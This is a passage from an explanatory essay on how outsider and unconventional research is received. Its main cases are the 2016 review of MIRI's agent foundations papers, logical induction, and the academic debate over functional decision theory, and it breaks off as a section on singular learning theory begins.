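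Kimmo Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, found that an equation can make research look better. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence to one of the abstracts with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in context. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

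Both results can be true because the readers and their tasks differed. Eriksson's participants only had to judge an abstract, and an equation they could not follow may have suggested expertise. A biologist who wants to build on a paper has to understand it. The biologists also resemble the participants with science degrees, who were not impressed by the equation. One person can react both ways, as Henry Wallace did when he liked path analysis without fully understanding it.

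Neither study shows how much notation delays the adoption of a correct method. Fawcett and Higginson did not add equations to papers at random, and papers with many equations may cover narrower questions, so fewer biologists need to cite them. The appendix result is some evidence against this explanation, since narrow papers also have appendices. Eriksson measured admiration for one meaningless equation, not whether people would use a method. His result does suggest that praise from people who cannot check the mathematics is weak evidence for it.

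### How a false paradigm can persist

In *Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat (2018) model mathematically how a whole field can stay wrong. Scientists in the model follow one of two paradigms, one of which describes reality better. Tenured scientists decide which younger ones get tenure and favour candidates who share their paradigm. Evidence also affects these decisions. Akerlof and Michaillat call its strength power, the probability that unbiased evaluators would reject a follower of the false paradigm.

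Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that 20% of tenured scientists follow the true paradigm and that young scientists adopt paradigms in the same proportions as their elders. Unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60% of candidates from the true paradigm and 50% of those from the false one, so the evidence favors the true paradigm only weakly. Each candidate faces one randomly chosen evaluator, who raises the chance of tenure by 20 percentage points if the candidate shares the evaluator's paradigm and lowers it by 20 if not.

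A candidate from the true paradigm has a 20% chance of meeting a friendly evaluator, so the chance of tenure is

0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 48%.

For a candidate from the false paradigm it is

0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 62%.

Followers of the true paradigm make up 0.2 × 0.48 / (0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.62), or 16%, of the newly tenured. If each generation replaces the last, their share falls to 12% in the next generation and keeps falling towards zero, even though the evidence favours the true paradigm throughout.

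With these numbers, the true paradigm spreads only if it starts with more than 37.5% of the field. If better evidence meant that unbiased evaluators would give tenure to only 20% of candidates from the false paradigm, their actual chance of tenure would fall to 32%, and the true paradigm's share would rise from 20% to 27% in one generation. With such evidence, the true paradigm would spread from any starting share above zero.

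The same favouritism also protects a field that is right. If 90% of its members follow the true paradigm, a false one has little chance of spreading, even when the evidence distinguishing them is weak. The model shows how a field could keep neglecting a correct idea, but a field's hostility to an idea is not evidence of which side is right.

How long a field can stay wrong about a formal method depends on whether the dispute is about its logic or its premises. A proof allows a very powerful test of whether conclusions follow from premises, so a field should not stay wrong about a theorem for long once people check it. There are often only weak tests of whether the premises fit the world, which was the question in dispute between Pearson's followers and Wright.

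### Papers that wake up late

Citation researchers use the term Sleeping Beauties for papers that go almost uncited for years and then suddenly become popular. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) summarises his earlier finding that when a paper has hardly any citations, its chance of becoming popular falls rapidly as the years pass, and that the length of the delay matters less for papers that have had a few citations all along.

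In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues measured delayed recognition across 22 million papers. Earlier researchers had set cut-offs for how long a paper must go with few citations, and how few, to count as a Sleeping Beauty, which made the phenomenon look rare. Ke and colleagues used a continuous measure instead and found that delayed recognition is a matter of degree and not exceptional. They also found that many papers were eventually recognized in a different discipline from the one they were published in. They note that standard citation models cannot predict delayed recognition, because in those models a paper either attracts citations early or never attracts many.

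One of their most extreme examples is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to sets of points, an origin of the technique now called principal component analysis. Its citations rose sharply only around 2002. Pearson was among the most powerful statisticians of his time, so low standing cannot explain the delay. But Harold Hotelling developed the technique independently in 1933, and people used it for decades without citing Pearson. A paper can therefore go largely uncited while its method is in wide use, so a count of sleeping papers does not measure how many methods people neglected.

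We also cannot tell from citation records how many correct methods are lost for good. A correct paper that nobody ever takes up leaves the same record as a wrong one that was rightly ignored, and someone would have to read a sample of both to tell them apart. The experiments on names do not answer this question, because they ended with a score or a recommendation, and authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere. Getting published was also not the main obstacle in the longest delays, since path analysis and instrumental variables were both in print for decades before many people used them.

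## The 2016 outside review of MIRI's mathematical papers

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked experts to review several mathematical papers by a group of outsiders, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), before deciding how much money to give it. Unknown authors often don't get such a thorough check. Open Philanthropy later published most of the reviews.

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was completely wrong, and by its own account MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main work, which is mathematical research on how an AI agent would ideally reason and make decisions.

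One of the central problems MIRI worked on was logical uncertainty, the question of how strongly to believe a mathematical statement that one could settle by calculation but hasn't. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and philosophers had discussed it since. MIRI approached it with tools from logic, computer science and machine learning, and wanted a general theory, not an efficient algorithm. Open Philanthropy noted that such work did not always fall within an academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

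### Five results and their readers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Its four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

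Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Few papers get such a careful reading, but the review was not a controlled experiment. The reviewers knew whose work they were reading and received no comparable papers by university researchers. MIRI considered the fifth result, logical induction, more impressive than its older results, but it had no external reviewer because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

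### Quality, progress and relevance

The reviewers' favorite paper was about programs that check proofs about programs like themselves. Suppose software installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will have to do the same for its successor. Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the software cannot simply use its own proof system to show that proofs in that system can be trusted.

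Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got round this with a series of slightly different systems. A system that assumes that n + 1 sets of a certain enormous size exist can show that proofs assuming only n of them are sound. Software that starts with ten such assumptions could in principle approve a chain of ten upgrades, giving up one assumption each time. They implemented the idea in HOL, a logic used in theorem-proving software.

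In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

The papers on logical uncertainty did worse. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" asks how to make forecasts when the answers arrive later and later. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof and thought they could probably be repaired with considerable effort. This reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in "a day or two". They also disagreed about novelty. The first cited earlier work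 that already allowed unbounded delays, while the second knew of no other paper on the subject. Both doubted that the results were very useful.

"Inductive Coherence" describes a way to give logically related statements compatible probabilities before anyone has proved them. One reviewer found the paper clear and its theorems apparently correct, but saw no reason to care about the particular properties the method guaranteed. The method's running time grows as a double exponential. If step n takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ operations, for example, step 5 takes about four billion and step 6 about 18 billion billion. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Of the published comments, this comes closest to judging the researchers as outsiders, though the reviewer admitted having only skimmed their other papers.

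Open Philanthropy's reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but, apart from the HOL paper, unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. This comparison may understate what MIRI as a whole had achieved, because it covers only the reviewed results, which Open Philanthropy had deliberately weighted towards the work of newer staff.

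The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall verdict on the work's relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic adviser.

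A paper could do well on one question and badly on another. One adviser considered the HOL paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners, which use logic when useful", and thought the problem it addressed would hardly arise for such systems.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, not to reward the papers, and because it thought its own assessment might be wrong.

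### MIRI's forecasts and replies

Before the reviews, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote down how he expected them to go. He published these forecasts with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" verdict from external reviewers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | Apparently correct, but poorly motivated |
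| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | Unimportant, with gaps in a proof |
| Optimal Predictors (unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | Strong praise |

His figures imply an expected 0.63 good verdicts, and one paper clearly got one. He was right about the general reception but wrong about which paper would do best. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. Afterwards he conceded that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" was a bit lax, and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications of the disputed steps. The theorem still seems to hold, and the review improved the paper.

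MIRI had also predicted that, without much more time to discuss the work, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, bad reviews are weak evidence about its progress. The HOL paper weakens this defence, because its external reviewer admired it even though it left out most of the AI motivation. But that paper belonged to an established specialty, and Kumar was already a major contributor to the HOL software. The reviewer may have admired it because it was better than the other papers, because it fitted an established field, or both.

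Soares argued that MIRI deliberately chose problems that were an "awkward fit for academia" because academics were likely to solve the others anyway. He accepted some of the criticism, writing that neither paper on logical uncertainty was very compelling by itself and that the notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

Soares rejected other objections. A specialist reviewer had asked why "Asymptotic Convergence" did not use a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a whole run of outcomes depends on one flip of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, by the end of the run the method assigns a probability near 1 to the next coin landing heads, although that coin is also fair. The reviewer had apparently missed this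 part of the paper's argument.

The disagreement over relevance was harder to resolve because it could not be settled by checking theorems. Soares thought it depended on how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and on whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

Yudkowsky made a different argument before the reviews, comparing MIRI's work with Judea Pearl's. He expected the techniques that would eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, as causal models do, so reviewers would think they could have found the techniques themselves. Reviewers may react this way to some good ideas, but they react the same way to trivial ones. AI researchers could test Pearl's networks by running programs such as Pathfinder, but MIRI had no comparable test to offer.

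### Beliefs as market prices

MIRI (2016) conceded that the reviews were generally negative, but replied that the two criticised papers had led directly to a more important result. "Inductive Coherence" respected logical relations between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence" learned how often similar statements were true. The simple methods for doing these two things did not work together, but *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a method that does both.

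Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any other truth, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Someone who follows them must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

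Logical induction treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. New theorems arrive every day, and traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. Each trader's strategy must be computable in polynomial time, meaning the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The market must set prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

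For example, take a slow program that outputs either 0 or 1 for every input. Suppose shares in "the output for input 7 is 0" and "the output for input 7 is 1" each trade at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will have to pay out exactly $1, making 20 cents without needing to know the output. If the same mispricing recurs for inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, the profits grow without limit. If the two prices added up to less than $1, a trader could profit by buying both shares. The prices must therefore add up to about $1, and they can settle into this pattern well before anyone has run the program on those inputs.

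Traders also force the market's prices to match frequencies. Suppose a share that pays $1 if a particular digit of π is 7 always sells for 20 cents, even for very late digits, and about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells 1,000 of these shares, each on a different digit, collects $200 and pays out about $100. The price has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

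Some statements can never be proved or disproved. If shares in a statement paid out only when someone found a proof of it, their prices would measure provability instead of truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by checking a trader's possible losses in every world that satisfies basic logic. A statement and its negation can then have probabilities that add up to 1 even if nobody can prove either.

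For any trader, there are prices at which that trader neither buys nor sells, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate them. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the large trader makes no trades.

Garrabrant and colleagues also listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. No computable method can have all 17. Their algorithm is also very inefficient, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Making 20 cents once, as in the example, is not an unlimited profit, so the market can misprice any particular statement badly. They called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

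One of the main objections to "Inductive Coherence" was that its properties seemed arbitrary. Logical induction addresses this objection because many of the properties people wanted follow from a single rule. The reviewers' complaints about running time and long-run guarantees apply equally to logical induction.

### The 2017 grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the amount it had decided against in 2016. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one close adviser and by the machine learning community in general. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

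This was partly deference to prestige, because two of the three qualifications concern the reviewer's reputation. The announcement gives neither the reviewer's name nor their reasons, so outsiders cannot judge the argument. But unlike in the experiments on names, the prestige was the reviewer's rather than the author's. A respected specialist had assessed work by people with little academic standing, much as Donald Richards did with Royen's proof.

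Richards, however, was judging whether a proof was correct, which other mathematicians could check. The researcher's enthusiasm for logical induction was partly a judgement of its value, on which experts can reasonably differ, so its weight as evidence depends on how many experts had considered the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a qualified reader has a 60% chance of loving an excellent result and a 20% chance of loving a mediocre one. A single reader chosen in advance is then three times as likely to love the result if it is excellent. If five such readers judge it independently, the chance that at least one loves it is 99% if it is excellent and 67% if it is mediocre, so finding one enthusiast is much weaker evidence of excellence. Open Philanthropy did not report how many qualified people had considered the result.

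Open Philanthropy kept its conclusion modest. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, and it wrote that it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review. But the review gave it better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One well-informed expert's enthusiasm is reasonable evidence for that claim, even when most other experts disagree. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. Relying on the review in this way seems a sensible use of scarce expertise, although publishing it would have made the decision more convincing.

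### The result and the institute since then

Garrabrant and colleagues published a shorter version of their paper as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which refers readers to the long version for the proofs. Logical induction assigns probabilities but does not tell an agent what to do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer built on it in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which develops a theory of choice for agents that cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know. Demski worked at MIRI, but Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, though that literature is small.

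In *Math for AI safety* (2026), Lionel Levine invites other mathematicians to work on AI safety. He discusses programs that can read each other's source code, and presents logical induction as one answer to how confident a program should be that another will cooperate when it hasn't yet found a proof. He also features a theorem, by a group that included MIRI researchers, that two programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Other researchers have since checked proofs of this kind in Lean. Levine's attention shows that this work has reached academic mathematics, but he is recruiting for AI safety, so his choice of topics is weak evidence of how widely mathematicians use it.

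From 2017 MIRI concentrated on more engineering-heavy research. In 2020 it said that this research, which did not include logical induction, had "largely failed". In 2023 it put policy and public communication first, because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time without political action. The next year it parted ways with its agent foundations team (MIRI, 2024). A staff member said the leadership did not have enough hope in the team's work to keep supporting it, though he still thought it was good that such work existed. Several former members looked for funding elsewhere, and a supporter who was helping them reported that they had received relatively little.

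The advisers' doubts about relevance have held up so far. They thought MIRI's work was least likely to help if deep learning produced the leading AI systems, which it has. According to Levine, current safety practice relies on reading the text that models write while they reason, and he mentions logical induction only when discussing programs that can read each other's code. No one seems to have used logical induction to train or monitor a leading model. Today's systems also resemble the adviser's "heuristic reasoners", since they produce formal proofs when a task calls for them but do not run on formal logic.

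In 2016 Soares wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He hoped that a better theory of reasoning would lead people to build AI they could understand. This has not happened, and Levine writes that even the engineers who design current systems often cannot understand how those systems think. The advisers were right that the theory would be of little use for such systems, but this does not settle whether it is safe to build them without a better theory of reasoning.

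## Functional decision theory and academic philosophers

MIRI also worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Philosophers had long debated the subject in journals, so this work had an obvious field to join, whereas the work on logical uncertainty hardly had one.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

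Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best effects. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes, and usually leave with $1,000.

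Evidential decision theory has trouble with a different case. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, so on the standard reading evidential decision theorists refrain, even though refraining doesn't lower their risk of cancer.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a theory meant to handle both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output everywhere that procedure is computed. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out what the agent's procedure will output, so the agent treats her prediction as varying with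 its choice. It calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential theorist, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box. A lesion doesn't compute anything, so in the smoking lesion problem the agent smokes.

The theory departs from both rivals if the opaque box becomes transparent, because a functional decision theorist who can see the million inside still leaves the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it with Derek Parfit's case of a driver who will rescue you from the desert only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 afterwards. In that case, people who would refuse to pay once they were safe mostly die.

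| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Don't smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem, million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Parfit's driver, after the rescue | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

The formal version uses Judea Pearl's graphs and his do-operator. A causal decision theorist intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the prediction unchanged. A functional decision theorist adds a variable for the output of the decision procedure, draws arrows from it to both the act and the prediction, and intervenes on that variable. Some of these arrows represent the fact that two systems are computing the same thing, not a causal link.

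### From a forum to a journal

The theory grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Dai (2009) wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his "timeless decision theory" soon, so Dai proposed an alternative. Dai imagined an AI that chooses an output by considering what would happen if its program, and every equivalent program, gave that output. This proposal became updateless decision theory. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

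One of Dai's examples involves a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, you receive $10,000, but only if a predictor thinks you would have paid on heads. With an accurate predictor, being disposed to pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. Dai did not explain how the agent should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. He left that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for somebody to design later.

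*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extended causal networks to represent correlated computations. Yudkowsky published it through his own institute, later renamed MIRI. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) identified two promising research directions: choosing policies, and reasoning about what would follow if a false logical statement were true. The 2017 paper combined these ideas under the name functional decision theory.

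Soares also wrote a shorter article, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. MIRI reports that a 2017 version went to a workshop and that the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted a revised version in November 2019. Philosophers disagree about the right answer to Newcomb's problem, so Levinstein and Soares (2020) did not rest their argument on it and looked for cases in which they thought the right answer was clearer.

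In one thought experiment, adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for you there. He predicts you perfectly unless you pay $1 for a truly random coin and let it decide. You value your life at $1,000. A causal decision theorist assumes her choice can't affect where Death is, so she thinks at least one city offers at least an even chance of survival, worth at least $500. The coin also offers an even chance, but it is worth only $499 after its price, so she declines it and always dies. A functional decision theorist expects Death to be in whichever city her decision procedure selects, so she values choosing without the coin at nothing and buys the coin, which is worth $499 to her.

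### Supposing that a mathematical fact were different

Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In December 2018 he published *On Functional Decision Theory*, which gives his reasons for not accepting the paper as it stood. His most serious objection is to the theory's central step. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the output is in fact "one box", the agent must still consider what would happen if it were "both boxes", which is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares do not define this supposition, and they call that gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

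When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that, on that reading, if the procedure had output "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay consistent, because an agent that remains sure of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out breaks the rules of probability.

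The philosopher William MacAskill raised related problems in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where he called the theory "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". He asked how anyone could tell whether two systems compute the same thing. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer may be computing a different function, or it may be computing the same function in a country where the minus sign means "positive". He thought nothing in the machine itself could settle which.

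The missing definition affects what the theory recommends. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem goes only by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't computing anyone's decision procedure, so MacAskill concludes that a functional decision theorist should take both boxes in this version and most others. Levinstein and Soares accept taking both boxes when the predictor goes only by eye colour. Their answer is consistent, but it limits the theory's distinctive advice to certain kinds of predictor, and without a definition nobody can say exactly which kinds.

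Abram Demski of MIRI answered at length in comments on MacAskill's critique. He pointed out that causal decision theorists also take their graph as given. He argued that logical induction largely deals with the worry about consistency, since it assigns probabilities without requiring certainty about every consequence of known facts. But he agreed that defining the supposition is a "grave difficulty", and expected that every decision theory would eventually have to face it.

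In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that the problem of reasoning from impossible suppositions arises only for an agent that is certain which procedure it uses. Most people are not certain, so when they suppose "my procedure outputs both boxes", they can imagine having a different procedure, which is possible. An AI that can read its own source code might be certain, and MIRI had such agents in mind. Philosophers have several accounts of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and Kocurek argues that the probabilities can stay consistent if one separates the theorist's logic from the logic the agent uses under the supposition. He considers the problem solvable but leaves open which solution is best. He is a causal decision theorist, so he had no stake in rescuing functional decision theory.

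### Comparison with Wright's diagrams

Sewall Wright also published a way to calculate from a diagram before anyone had a rigorous theory of such diagrams. Henry Niles complained that Wright could not justify treating a few variables as a closed system, much as Schwarz and MacAskill complain that nobody has said when to draw a non-causal arrow. Given a graph, both Wright's method and functional decision theory produce definite answers. Later researchers worked out the theory Wright lacked, and Kocurek's paper is a reason to think someone could do the same for functional decision theory.

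But Wright's arrows already stood for physical influences, and he could check his diagram against inbred guinea pigs. Nobody can make a correctly working calculator return a different sum to see what else changes. The closest experiment is to install a different program in the agent and check whether the predictor changes her forecast. This ordinary causal experiment would show which program a designer should install, but a causal decision theorist could accept the result and still deny that the program, once installed, chooses rationally.

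The two cases also differ in what the missing theory would settle. Sociologists wanted the estimates path analysis produces enough to use the method before its foundations were rigorous. Functional decision theory produces advice, and philosophers who reject that advice would still have their reasons even with a perfect definition.

### Blackmail and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that agents who follow functional decision theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which outcomes one compares. Suppose you can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never face such a threat again. A functional decision theorist refuses, because blackmailers rarely bother people they predict will refuse. Among people being blackmailed, those who pay do far better, though refusers may do better over whole lifetimes. Schwarz adds that a causal decision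 theorist with enough pride would also refuse, so one can explain the appeal of refusing without a new theory.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so the theory recommends that he have children and be miserable. A commenter answered that the theory makes such a man more likely to exist. Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which the theory's followers do better here.

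MacAskill offers a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right. She wrote a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should take Left and burn to death, because if your decision procedure output "Left", she would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

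Demski replies that one should judge a policy by the odds before the prediction, as one judges a bet before the dice land. Suppose you value your life at a trillion trillion dollars. Being disposed to take Left then costs $1 on average, compared with $100 for Right. A person who sees the bomb has made an excellent bet and lost. This argument assumes that the simulation saw a bomb too. Another commenter noted that if it saw an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when the box is empty and Right when it holds a bomb.

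Both sides can accept these sums and still disagree about what to do on seeing the bomb. MacAskill thinks defenders of functional decision theory have confused the best act with the best procedure to have. In his view, a causal decision theorist can say it is good to be someone who cooperates, even when cooperating isn't the best act. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a causal decision theorist would choose to stop using causal decision theory in future problems of this kind, and that a correct theory of rationality should not recommend its own replacement. Some causal decision theorists accept that consequence. MacAskill's distinction fits the bomb case well, but AI designers still have to decide what procedure to build, which is the question Dai began with.

 

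Whether an agent does better as a one-boxer or a two-boxer depends on the world it lives in. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, imagines a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but people who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on behaviour in the problem at hand, which would exclude the demon. Schwarz thinks this standard is tailored to their theory. A reader of his post replied that people reward trustworthiness every day, while such demons are rare. That is plausible, but nobody in the exchange had counted how often either situation occurs.

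*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, described the debate as an impasse. It proposed keeping the theory's advice but justifying it as a way of cooperating with one's past self.

### Why the journal rejected the paper

Schwarz denies that the journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares for being outsiders. He had recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round, and the editors turned it down. He thought the paper made a significant point and could probably have been published after more work.

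Many of his complaints concern clarity. He said the paper often confuses what would happen if you took one box with what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box. If you can see that the box is empty, you would naturally say that taking only that box would get you nothing. He also faulted the paper for ignoring most versions of causal decision theory, and for not mentioning Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, which defend similar ideas. The public version does list a 1994 article by Gauthier among its forerunners, along with work by Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham.

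A referee is not a neutral judge of his own fairness, but the publication of Levinstein and Soares's article supports his account. The article defended the same theory and admitted that there was "as yet no full theory of counterlogicals", and a leading journal still published it. It also had a philosopher as co-author, different test cases and different referees, so nobody can say which of these made the difference.

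### The cost of submitting to journals

Stuart Armstrong had less success with a related theory. His *Anthropic Decision Theory* concerns choices by agents who don't know which of several similar observers they are, and he describes it as a version of updateless and functional decision theory. By his account on LessWrong, he submitted it to seven philosophy journals and rewrote it several times, but never got it accepted. The seven included the *Journal of Philosophy*, which accepted Levinstein and Soares's article. Some reviewers thought Armstrong's paper was unimportant or were committed to treating the subject as a question about probabilities. Others thought he explained it badly but disagreed about what was wrong with the explanation. Armstrong believed the paper didn't fit the specialties philosophers divide the subject into.

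Dai gave up much sooner. As an intern at an industrial laboratory, he spent a month or two writing up an improvement to a cryptographic tool, with help from a former professor. A leading conference rejected it with comments so short that he could not tell how to improve the paper, and he concluded that the reviewers had missed the main idea. He decided posting ideas to a mailing list brought faster and better feedback. Another participant in the same discussion had found academic publishing more pleasant and thought tailoring a paper to its audience made the work stronger.

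These are authors' recollections of their own rejections, and Schwarz notes that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so insiders have similar stories. The difference may be that an academic who needs publications has a reason to revise and try another journal, while someone like Dai can stop after one attempt. Journals will then contain little work by people like Dai, even if referees treat every submission fairly.

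## Singular learning theory and infra-Bayesianism

Singular learning theory and infra-Bayesianism are two other mathematical agendas that spread through LessWrong. Their researchers did keep submitting to journals and conferences, and in 2025 leading machine-learning venues published work on both. Singular learning theory describes how redundant parameters affect what a model learns. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to learn and act when none of an agent's hypotheses describes its world exactly. Several outside research groups now use singular learning theory, but hardly anyone beyond the founders' circle uses infra-Bayesianism.

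### The learning coefficient

A Bayesian who compares models on n data points gives each one, roughly, the score

nL + (d/2) log n,

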